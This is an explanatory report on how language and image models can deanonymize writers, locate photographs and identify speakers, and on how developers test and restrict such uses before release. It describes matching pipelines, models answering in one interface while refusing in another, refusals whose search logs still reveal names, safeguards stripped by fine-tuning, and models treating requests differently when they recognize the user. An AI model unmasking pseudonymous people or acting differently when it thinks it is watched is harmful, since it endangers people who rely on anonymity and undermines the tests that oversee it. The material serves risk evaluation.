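The group needed to know which accounts belonged to the same person without identifying anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. For one test, they chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the group then tried to match them to the LinkedIn profiles. For other tests, they split one Reddit user's comments into two artificial accounts and tried to match those.

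The matching has four stages:

1. Extraction: a language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. Search: the system turns the summaries into embeddings and finds the most similar candidates.
3. Reasoning: a language model picks the best candidate on the shortlist, or none.
4. Calibration: the system ranks its matches by confidence, so that it can give no answer when it is unsure.

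Recall is the share of people with a match whom the system correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. If it answers for 60 of 100 such people and gets 54 right, its recall is 54% and its precision is 90%. The table shows recall when the system had to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to one of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

| Method | At 90% precision | At 98% precision | At 99% precision |
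|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings. Its inventors designed it for tables of data, so it is a weak baseline for free text. Embedding search is a fairer baseline, and adding the reasoning stage to it doubled recall at 90% precision.

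The figures at 99% precision are less stable. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 right answers and four or five wrong ones, so one or two more mistakes could change the recall considerably. In the group's test that varied the number of candidates, recall at 99% precision was 33.0% with all 89,000 candidates.

People who had written more were much easier to match. In a test with 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in different forums, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those with ten or more in common. In another test, each user's comments were split into two halves a year apart, and the system still matched about a third of the accounts at 99% precision, choosing from 10,000 candidates.

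The group also gave profiles to a language model that could search the web. The model named 226 of 338 Hacker News users with 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. Of 36 Reddit users who had discussed their careers, it named nine correctly and one incorrectly.

Another test used people whose names really were hidden. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists. Li (2026) showed in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that a model with web search could match research projects in the interviews to published papers. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists. They had no official answers to check against, but judged that their system had named nine correctly and two incorrectly.

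### Larger crowds and false matches

More candidates make the task harder, but only gradually. For the LinkedIn profiles, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase costs about nine percentage points, which would leave 45% at one million. No test went that far.

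In those tests, every person had a match among the candidates. In practice, many people who write under a pseudonym would not. If π is the share of people who have a match,

precision = π × R / [π × R + π × M + (1 − π) × F]

where R is recall, M is the rate of wrong answers for people who have a match, and F is the rate of answers for people who don't. Suppose R is 50% and both M and F are 5%. If everyone has a match, precision is 91%. If one person in 100 has a match, it drops to 9%.

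Lermen and colleagues report that a simpler version of their Reddit system still had a recall of about 9% at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. This result depends on the system giving no answers for roughly 5,000 people without a match, since one wrong match would have pushed precision below 5%. If the system's true rate of wrong matches were 0.06%, it could easily make no errors in a sample that size, but its precision would be under 2%. They acknowledge that estimates for such rare matches vary a lot, but still conclude that the method can work in these conditions.

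A false match can do as much harm as an invented face. It may also be more convincing, because the system can support it with a list of real coincidences.

### Naming a writer from one text

By late 2026, some models could name writers without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no web access or list of candidates. One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5% of the time, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash managed 5.4%. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

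These reviewers were mostly researchers whose signed work the models could have learned from. Accuracy was much lower for people who had written little in public. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of recent comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but for only 2% of comments by users who hadn't posted there in that time. When it was at least 25% confident, it was right 87% of the time.

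Text models can identify writers from both subject matter and wording. Given a few keywords about a research paper's topic, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of its authors 12% of the time. The title and abstract raised this to 53%, and the full text to 76%. When another model reworded the texts, accuracy barely fell for papers but dropped from about 41% to 15% for a set of private reviews. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports a study in which AI editing also made writers' personal traits harder to determine.

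### Location and attributes from photographs

Many language models also accept photographs. Road markings, shop signs and plants in a street scene can point to a region. *Not Where You Think* (2026) explains that reasoning models can compare possible answers and use web search to check them.

In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), most of the 13 models tested located photographs better than people without special training. But *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found that all the models it tested struggled with photographs from South Korea when they had no other information. These findings are compatible because a model can beat an untrained person and still be many kilometers off. With revealing captions, the best models placed more than 45% of the South Korean photographs within a kilometer. Models have improved since then, and *GeoCloak* (2026) describes their accuracy as approaching street level.

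*Beyond PII* (2025) notes that researchers have extended attribute inference to images. A photograph of a desk may suggest its owner's occupation or religion even if nobody is in the picture. A reviewer should test photographs with and without their captions, and compare the model's guesses with what volunteers say about themselves rather than with what other people infer.

### Objections and replies

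The group posted a summary of its de-anonymization study online under the same title, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*. One reader objected that the test users had not been trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page is probably also less careful about mentioning an employer. Another commenter thought the redacted interviews were the closest to a proper test.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of false matches should still carry over, because a well-calibrated system would not make more wrong guesses about people who reveal less. Even if that is true, precision could fall sharply. A system that names 54 people in 100 correctly and six incorrectly has a precision of 90%. If it named only five in 100 more careful users correctly and still named six incorrectly,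 its precision would be 45%.

The ICML reviews are better evidence against the objection, because reviewers expect their names to stay hidden from the authors they criticize. The reviews show that anonymity can fail for people who have published a lot under their own names, but they don't show that it fails for someone who has published almost nothing.

Lermen and colleagues largely accept another objection, that a skilled investigator could already do all this, but argue that the cost has fallen. Staab and colleagues estimated that profiling with a language model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than with human labelers. At $1 to $4 per search, somebody could try to identify 1,000 critics of a company for a few thousand dollars. The change may now go beyond cost, since it is far from clear that an investigator could name a Reddit user from one comment without looking anything up,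 though Desai and colleagues did not test people on the task.

The February study's precautions also limit what others can check. Lermen and colleagues did not try to unmask truly pseudonymous accounts on Reddit or Hacker News, published no names from the interviews, and withheld their code and processed data. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the work. The researchers argue that the capability already existed and people needed to know about it.

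### Refusals and retesting

Profiling a writer needs only the ordinary chat interface. In *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, Willison (2026) describes profiling commenters this way, mainly to avoid long arguments with people who have a history of arguing in bad faith. He calls the ease of it "a little creepy".

The ability has also grown with general capability. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 31% of the Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Accuracy also rose with more reasoning, from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest on a small group of accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only slightly familiar. A developer therefore can't rely on a reassuring result from the previous model or from a test at a low reasoning setting.

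Refusals depend on the product as well as the model. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface. A model may also refuse to name someone after its searches have already found them. Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested models on 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. Under privacy instructions, some set-ups never gave a correct name, yet their searches found the right person for up to 62% of the interviews. A user who could see the search results could read the name there.

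A reviewer can adapt the earlier speaker identification test by replacing the recordings with the volunteers' unpublished writing. The test should cover every interface and the highest reasoning setting, and the reviewer should check the search logs for names that the final answer leaves out.

Testers' identities can affect test results. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that models can recognize some people by their writing style, and can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. Some test requests should therefore come from people the model is unlikely to recognize, through accounts that don't reveal where they work.

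## Measuring what a release adds and choosing safeguards

Suppose a reviewer finds that a new image editor can outline every person in a photograph. People can already do that with SAM 3, so this result alone doesn't show that releasing the editor would change anything. The decision depends on uplift, which is how much better or more cheaply people can do a task with the released model than with what was already available.

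### Comparing a generator with existing tools

The right comparison is the best specialist tool an ordinary user can obtain. A lip-reading model that a company keeps to itself doesn't count, however accurate it is. The reviewer should compare the generator and the specialist on five points:

- Accuracy, measured on the same recordings or pictures.
- Cost, including hardware and the time each item takes.
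- Skill. Typing a request into an app takes much less than installing research code.
- Languages and conditions, such as poor lighting or a language with little training video.
- Ease of detection, meaning whether anyone could notice or trace the use. A request to a website leaves a record with the company that runs it, while a program on a laptop may leave none.

A generator can be as accurate as a specialist model and still add very little to what people can already do. Qwen-Edit-2511, whose developers had trained it on depth examples, made smaller depth errors than the specialist model Depth Anything V2 on two of the four test sets that Di and colleagues used. But it needed 62 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 3.5 and was about 550 times slower, so few people who want to measure distances in photographs would choose it.

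### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. Their assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
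3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily new defenses could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The group applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They also worked through two cases of their own. They judged that the models of early 2024 added little marginal risk for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image generators made it possible with far less skill. Users could fine-tune a generator to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the tuned model, people without any expertise could use it.

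Specialist tools arguably make most inverse uses redundant. OpenCLIP usually labels photographs better than Stable Diffusion, and much faster. Ordinary face recognition identified people in the Epstein photographs without a generator. In Liu and colleagues' lip-reading tests, most of the improvement came from real footage, not generated clips. Someone determined to identify a stranger would choose the specialist tool, so restricting the generator would protect few people and deprive many others of something useful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

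This argument is convincing for most perception tasks, such as outlining objects and estimating distance. It is weaker for lip-reading in languages with little video and for naming a writer from a single comment, where there may be no specialist tool of similar quality. It also leaves out people who would never look for a specialist tool. For example, the users who had Grok invent a face for the masked agent in Minneapolis only needed to type a request.

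Critics of marginal risk mostly object to how developers choose the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the general approach sensible. But a developer can compare a new model with human performance, models from a particular year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes modern AI.

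Suppose ten successive generators each lower the error rate of lip-reading by one percentage point. Each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they lower the rate by ten points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they measure what each model adds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must not justify new open-weight releases by comparing them with earlier ones, because nobody can effectively withdraw the weights afterwards.

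According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework formally allows comparisons with competitors as a justification for deployment. But GovAI points out that a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model and safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second app that invents faces for masked people would probably hurt more bystanders even if the first app was just as bad.

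A reviewer can deal with much of this by setting two limits, one on how much the generator improves on the best tool available today and one on its overall performance. The second limit shouldn't change when a competitor releases something. Both should use absolute amounts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Because heart attacks kill far more people, the same percentage rise in both would cause many more additional deaths from heart attacks.

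Neither limit accounts for what people would lose if the developer withheld the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks, so the developer has to do that separately.

### False matches and bystanders

A recognizer that sounds accurate can be wrong almost every time it flags someone. Suppose it finds 90% of the people it is looking for and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. An operator uses it to search a million people for one person:

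- Expected correct flags: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9
- Expected false flags: 0.001 × 999,999 ≈ 1,000
- Chance that a flag is right: 0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

Only about one flag in 1,100 is right. Even if the recognizer found the target every time, only about one flag in 1,000 would be right, because nearly all the flags are for the other 999,999 people. For half the flags to be right, the recognizer could wrongly flag no more than about one person in a million.

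The number of people searched matters just as much. If the operator already knows that the person is one of 1,000 hotel guests, the same recognizer produces about one false flag, and a flag is right about 47% of the time. A match that is nearly worthless alone can therefore be useful when combined with other clues.

Investigators don't always treat it that way. The following cases involve ordinary face recognition, not converted generators, but a false match from a generator could do the same harm.

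- Police in Florida arrested Richard Dillon over an attempt to lure a child away from a restaurant. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on a face match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. He was later cleared. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.
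- A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match, as McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence.
- In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective over an arrest for check fraud. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The complaint says the detective's own department allowed face matches only as leads.

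If that complaint is right, a written warning that matches are only leads is a weak safeguard. A developer should assume that some users will act on a single match.

A release threshold for identification should therefore limit the number of false flags per search, for a group as large as users are likely to search. If the limit is one false flag, the recognizer in the example just about passes for 1,000 people, but exceeds the limit a thousandfold for a million. The developer also needs a limit on correct matches, because even a recognizer that never made a mistake would be extremely dangerous for a witness in hiding.

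### Testing what users could get out of a model

These comparisons are useful only if the reviewer gets roughly as much out of the generator as a capable user would. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation. If the reviewer does too little of it, a risky release can look safe.

In Jadon and colleagues' work on the smaller FLUX.2 Klein, tuning raised the model's ReasonSeg score from 24.1 to 67.9. A reviewer who had set the limit at 50 and tested only the untuned model would have found it well under the limit and approved it. A test of surface normals would have been just as misleading, because only a tuned generator could draw them reliably.

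The reviewer should therefore fix a tuning budget before testing starts, because otherwise they may be tempted to stop at the first reassuring result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of user: ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the budget should be at least as large as a professional team could use, because one such team can convert the model and post the result for everyone else. Jadon and colleagues' roughly 1,200 processor-hours is a reasonable starting point for an image generator.

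Some of the budget should go on trying different fine-tuning settings, because test results are sensitive to choices such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The specialist tool should get the same budget, or the comparison will exaggerate what the generator adds.

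The reviewer also needs to test several prompt formats. In Di and colleagues' tests, specifying the colors of the answer helped Seedream 5.0 a lot, but a still more detailed prompt lowered its score from 40.1 to 37.5. The reviewer should choose the best format using a small set of practice examples and report the score it gets on different examples. Picking the best answer to each test question, as in some of the Veo 3 results, would overstate what a user could achieve.

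A review also goes out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change. The developer makes all of these changes, but a newly published conversion method can make even an unchanged model more capable, so it should also trigger a new test. If the weights are already public, the test can't undo the release, but it can inform warnings and the decision about the next version.

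All this takes a lot of resources, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with tests that take few, because a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed at real ones. That is sensible if the model fails because it lacks the ability, but many of the failures described above came from the format of the answer. Before accepting a failure, the reviewer should check that the model can answer in the same format on a very easy task. For an open-weight model, the reviewer should also check that the failure persists after tuning.

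### Safeguards for each route

| Safeguard | Route it restricts | How users may get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and input checks | Prompting; guessing what is hidden | Different wording or another interface |
| Withheld probability scores | Scoring candidate labels | Generating many examples of each label |
| Review of fine-tuning jobs | Fine-tuning | Training data that looks harmless |
| Limits on bulk generation | Training a recognizer on generated data | Many accounts |
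| Staged access | All four, for as long as access is limited | Waiting for wider release |
| License terms | None directly | Ignoring them |

Refusals work only if a request looks suspicious and the product reliably detects that. Grok complied with most of the "unblur" requests that Bellingcat found. Claude Fable 5.2 declined to name the writers of many Reddit comments in one interface and very few in another. Input checks could stop some of these requests before they reach the model, for example by detecting a black box over a face. Neither safeguard would do much to stop someone from collecting clips to train a lip-reading model, because each request would just be for a video of a person speaking.

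Withholding probability scores stops users from scoring captions directly, but it gives little protection if they can generate pictures in bulk. Qi and colleagues' method, which compares photographs with generated examples of each label, was more accurate than direct scoring.

Fine-tuning jobs are hard to review because training for an inverse use can look innocent. A reviewer who sees a set of street scenes with the people painted red can't tell whether the customer is designing a crosswalk or following protesters. Casper and colleagues list detecting deliberately disguised harmful training data as an open problem. A developer can do better than reviewing the data by running the recognition tests on the tuned model before the customer can use it.

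Limits on bulk generation are easier to evaluate. At 100 clips a day, one account would need about 36 years to collect 1.3 million clips, enough to match the *SynthVSR* archive, but 1,000 accounts would need 13 days. The limit therefore has to apply to people or organizations rather than to single accounts, which means checking identities or looking for accounts that act together. It also has to be low enough to work for languages where a small archive is already useful.

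Staged access gives the developer time to find uses that the review missed. Z.AI, a Chinese AI company that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners. It then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework presents this as good practice but gives no evidence that it prevented misuse. Another option is to keep part of the model on the developer's servers while the rest runs on the user's device. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down.

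License terms can influence companies that worry about lawsuits, but they are often missing. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, had an acceptable use policy. Such policies are also hard to enforce, because US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that users can reach only through a link, and common open-source licenses grant rights so broad that they conflict with limits on use.

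In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licenses from datasets through models to applications. When a model had an AI-specific license, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, applications built on it kept that license in only 4.2% of cases. The study tracked license labels, so the legal restrictions may still apply in some of the other cases, but a programmer who sees only the application's label would not know about them.

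### After the weights are public

Once people can download a model, they can use all four routes and switch off any separate filter that came with it. Refusals that the developer trained into the model take a little longer to remove. Casper and colleagues report that, in independent tests, even the best methods for making such safeguards hard to remove withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Methods that withstand thousands of steps may not help much more, because running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

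For some dangers, a developer can remove the relevant material before training. Casper and colleagues describe evidence that filtering out whole scientific fields gives more lasting protection than adding refusals afterwards. Filtering is much less promising for inverse uses, because a lip-animation model has to learn how mouths move when people speak, and a language model picks up clues about writers from ordinary text. Removing people's names from picture captions might make an image generator worse at naming them, but a user with named photographs could restore that ability with further training.

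The developer can still leave components out of the download. A voice cloner might work without its speaker encoder by using ready-made voices, and users of a talking-face generator don't need the lip-reading model that helped train it. A skilled user could get a similar component elsewhere or train one, so leaving these out mainly removes a convenience. Websites that host models can also remove versions tuned for surveillance, but they can't delete copies already downloaded.

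As a result, the decision to publish weights has to be based on what the tuned model can do without safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models for much the same reason. They sort releases into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspension.

### A worked release decision

The developer, the languages and all the numbers in this example are invented.

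A developer wants to publish the weights of a talking-face generator. Before testing, its reviewers set two limits for lip-reading:

- The generator may lower the word error rate (WER) by at most 3 percentage points compared with the best tool a user could already obtain.
- It may not bring the WER below 50% in any language where existing tools are still above that level. The reviewers believe that a transcript of a silent conversation becomes useful to an eavesdropper at about 50%.

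The reviewers film volunteers without sound from across a room. The generator and the existing tools each get 1,000 processor-hours of tuning. They train every lip-reading model five times, and the results vary by about one point.

| Language | Best existing tool, tuned | With the generator, untuned | With the generator, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36% | 36% | 35% |
| A language with 30 hours of transcribed video | 62% | 61% | 47% |

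In English, the one-point gain could be chance, and existing tools already have a WER below 50%. If this were the only result, the argument that specialist tools make the generator redundant would hold, and the developer could publish the weights. In the other language, the tuned generator lowers the WER by 15 points, to below 50%, which crosses both limits. Reviewers who had skipped the tuning would have seen a one-point gain and approved the release.

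No safeguard that lasts after publication would prevent this use, so the developer considers offering the generator only through a website. The result with the tuned generator required 500 hours of generated video, or 180,000 ten-second clips. At 50 clips a day, one account would need almost ten years to collect them. Since people can open several accounts, the reviewers also test what 20 accounts could collect in a month without tuning the generator, which is 30,000 clips, or about 83 hours. A lip-reading model trained on those clips has a WER of 62%, no better than the existing tool.

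The website therefore passes both limits, and the downloadable version doesn't. In the scheme by Tse and colleagues, this would be a yellow case. The developer releases the generator on these conditions:

1. Each verified customer can make 50 clips a day. The developer looks for groups of accounts that appear to be collecting clips together.
2. Customers can't fine-tune the generator themselves. If a film studio needs another language, the developer does the tuning and repeats the lip-reading test before giving the studio access.
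3. A university team that makes captions for deaf speakers of the second language can use the tuned weights under contract, on secured computers. The 15-point gain could help these speakers a great deal, and the developer accepts a small risk that the weights will leak.
4. The reviewers repeat the tests before any change in access, and whenever someone publishes a better way to train lip-readers on generated video.
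5. If a free tool reaches 47% in the second language, the reviewers reconsider the limits but don't lift them automatically, because a second easy way to eavesdrop could still increase the number of people who do it.

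## What published release reviews tested

Published reviews cover recognition much less thoroughly than the review in the invented example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report many tests for harmful output, such as violent pictures and help with weapons. Of seven reviews they published between 2024 and 2026, only two describe testing whether a model would identify people. Both cover voice models, and only one gives figures.

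OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that accepts and produces speech, text and pictures, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers ChatGPT's newer voice models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) cover successive image generators. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for much of its safety information, because Google developed the image generator from Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is the card for a later generator.

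| Review | Inputs and outputs | Harms tested | Inverse uses tested | Result for inverse uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, August 2024 | Text, sound, pictures and video to text, sound and pictures | Disallowed content, voice imitation, severe risks | Naming speakers, inferring their traits | 98% correct refusals to name a speaker; 84% correct handling of trait questions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Text, pictures, sound and video to text | Six content policies, severe risks | None named | None |
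| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | Text and pictures to pictures | The same policies; severe risks through Gemini 3 Pro | None named | None |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Text and pictures to pictures and text | The same policies; severe risks through Gemini 3.1 Pro | None named | None |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Text and pictures to pictures | Pictures that break its policies, biology | None named | None |
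| OpenAI, GPT-Live, July 2026 | Speech to speech | Disallowed content, emotional reliance | Naming speakers, inferring their traits | No separate score |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Text and pictures to pictures | Nine categories of harmful picture, biology, cybersecurity | None named | None |

A developer may have run tests that its card omits. OpenAI calls the risks it describes for GPT-4o illustrative, and Google DeepMind writes that its evaluations were not limited to the types it lists. Developers sometimes say that they skipped a test. OpenAI, for example, says it did not test GPT-Live for the ability to speed up AI research, because the voice models were less capable than one of its existing text models. When a card doesn't mention recognition, readers can't tell whether the developer tested it and kept the result private, and they have no figure to compare with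 a specialist tool's.

### Voice models

In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI had already anticipated that the model could be used to identify people from photographs. For GPT-4o, it recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. They spoke 45 languages between them and tested areas that included identifying people, guessing locations and perceiving emotions. OpenAI then turned some of their findings into numerical tests.

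GPT-4o should identify people from the words in a recording rather than from the speaker's voice. If a stranger recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, the model should attribute the words to Abraham Lincoln. It may also give a name mentioned in the recording. If a celebrity reads a random sentence, it should refuse to say who is speaking. The table shows how often the model followed these rules.

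| Behavior | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to name someone from their voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answering when the request is allowed | 70% | 83% |
| Handling questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

These figures give 15 and 13 points for the first two improvements, but OpenAI gives 14 and 12 in the text of the card. Rounding could explain the difference. The card's section on speaker identification does not state how many recordings or speakers the test used.

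The 98% measures how often the model refuses, not how well it recognizes voices. A model that could name nobody could get the same score as one that could name everybody. The chance that a single request produces the right name is

P(right name) = (1 − r) × a

where r is the refusal rate and a is the accuracy when the model answers. The card gives only r. He, Qi and colleagues later measured an average accuracy of 51% for 12 public figures. With a refusal rate of 98%, that would make the chance of getting the right name about 1% per request. But a user can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting past the refusal, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 18% of the time.

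GPT-4o also refused much less often in that study. It answered about 26 of 31 clips of Donald Trump, whereas at a 2% failure rate it would be expected to answer fewer than one. The researchers may have worded their requests differently or tested another version of the model, and few voices are as familiar as Trump's. Still, the result shows that a refusal rate from one test may not hold in another setting.

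OpenAI could also have estimated accuracy. The early version answered 17% of the requests it should have refused, so testers could have counted how many of those answers gave the right name. A reviewer who has a version without refusal training can measure accuracy on every recording.

OpenAI distinguishes between personal traits that a recording could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, and those it could not, such as race, occupation, religion or intelligence. GPT-4o is supposed to answer questions about accents cautiously and refuse to guess how intelligent someone is. The 84% figure combines both kinds of question, so the remaining 16% could be mostly needless but harmless refusals to describe accents, or mostly guesses about people's religion.

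OpenAI's distinction also assumes that audio alone can't establish a speaker's occupation, which reviewers should test. The classifiers in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* identified speakers' professions more accurately than chance, so a recording may contain some evidence about occupation. Refusing to guess is still sensible, because weak evidence produces many wrong answers. But reviewers who class a trait as impossible to infer have little reason to measure how well the model infers it. OpenAI's examples of the two kinds of trait include neither age nor health.

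The card contains other evidence that GPT-4o picks up what makes a voice distinctive. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. To stop this, OpenAI built a classifier that compares the voice in the output with the approved one and cuts off the reply if they don't match. In internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and in English about four in 100 of its alarms were false. It is in effect a speaker verification system, but it only has to recognize a few preset voices, so its success doesn't show how well it would identify a stranger by voice.

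For GPT-Live, red teamers tested speaker identification and sensitive traits along with topics such as self-harm and scams. They worked without the finished product's filters, starting with a version that had no safety training, and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. Because of the early results, OpenAI concentrated on problems such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It reports that the model's responses in some other areas, such as voice cloning and impersonation, complied with its policies from the start, but doesn't say whether speaker identification was one of those areas. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether GPT-Live refuses to name speakers more or less reliably than GPT-4o did.

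The numerical tests of GPT-Live would have been hard to reuse for testing recognition. One set came from recordings that users had agreed to share, after OpenAI had taken steps to remove personal information, so testers would have had no names to check a guess against. The other set consisted of written prompts that a program turned into speech, so the voices did not belong to the people supposedly making the requests. Both sets are suitable for testing whether a spoken request produces a harmful answer. To test recognition, OpenAI would need recordings of consenting people whose identities and traits it knew.

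GPT-Live can also hand complex work to OpenAI's other models. A voice model might refuse to name a speaker but pass on their words to a text model that can infer something about who said them. A reviewer therefore needs to test the models together. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for GPT-Live-1.1. Anyone assessing the current voice product should check that card for a speaker identification score.

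Research papers may include an ethics statement instead of a model card. Speech2Face's statement covered the average-looking faces the model produces but left out the embeddings used to generate them. Oh and colleagues had used those embeddings to find speakers in a gallery of faces. A list of every output would have shown that the statement omitted them.

### OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI tests its image generators by trying to make them produce pictures that break its rules. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, its testers wrote 3,112 prompts to do this. In the standard mode, 685 of the pictures broke the rules. Filters on the prompts and pictures caught 658 of these, leaving 27 that a user could have seen, so OpenAI reports a safe outcome for 99.1% of the prompts. In a slower mode that reasons before drawing, pictures broke the rules less often, in 464 of 6,944 attempts. The filters caught a smaller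 share of these, 87.5% instead of 96.1%, but the overall rate of safe outcomes was almost the same.

The ChatGPT Images 2.5 card breaks the results down by category. Its main model, Sunburst, showed an unsafe picture in response to 1.09% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. The rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52% for sexual content and from 1.06% to 0.35% for political content. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often the models showed unsafe pictures was statistically significant. The figures for sexual content, for example, are consistent with four unsafe pictures in 193 prompts for the old model and one for the new.

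None of these scores measures how the generators respond to a request to uncover a hidden face. An invented face usually looks like an ordinary portrait, so a filter that checked only the finished picture would usually let it through. The filter would also have to check the uploaded photograph and the user's request. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5 has a check of this kind, which analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together to find malicious edits. It could plausibly stop an unmasking request, but OpenAI does not report how often it does.

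The closest published score is for a miscellaneous category that includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the prompts in that category. The category also covers religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards, so a model could score well on it and still uncover faces on request.

OpenAI also labels its pictures with metadata that records where a file came from and with SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. An investigator with the right tool might use the watermark to show that a supposed photograph of a masked agent was AI-generated. People who see the picture on social media would notice nothing unusual, so the labels would do little to stop a false accusation from spreading in the first few hours.

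The tests for biological and cyber risks are closer to what a recognition test would require. For version 2.0, testers asked for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a beginner make dangerous substances. An expert on biological weapons examined the results and found a few accurate enough to be of some help. OpenAI responded by treating the generator as highly capable in biology and blocking such pictures.

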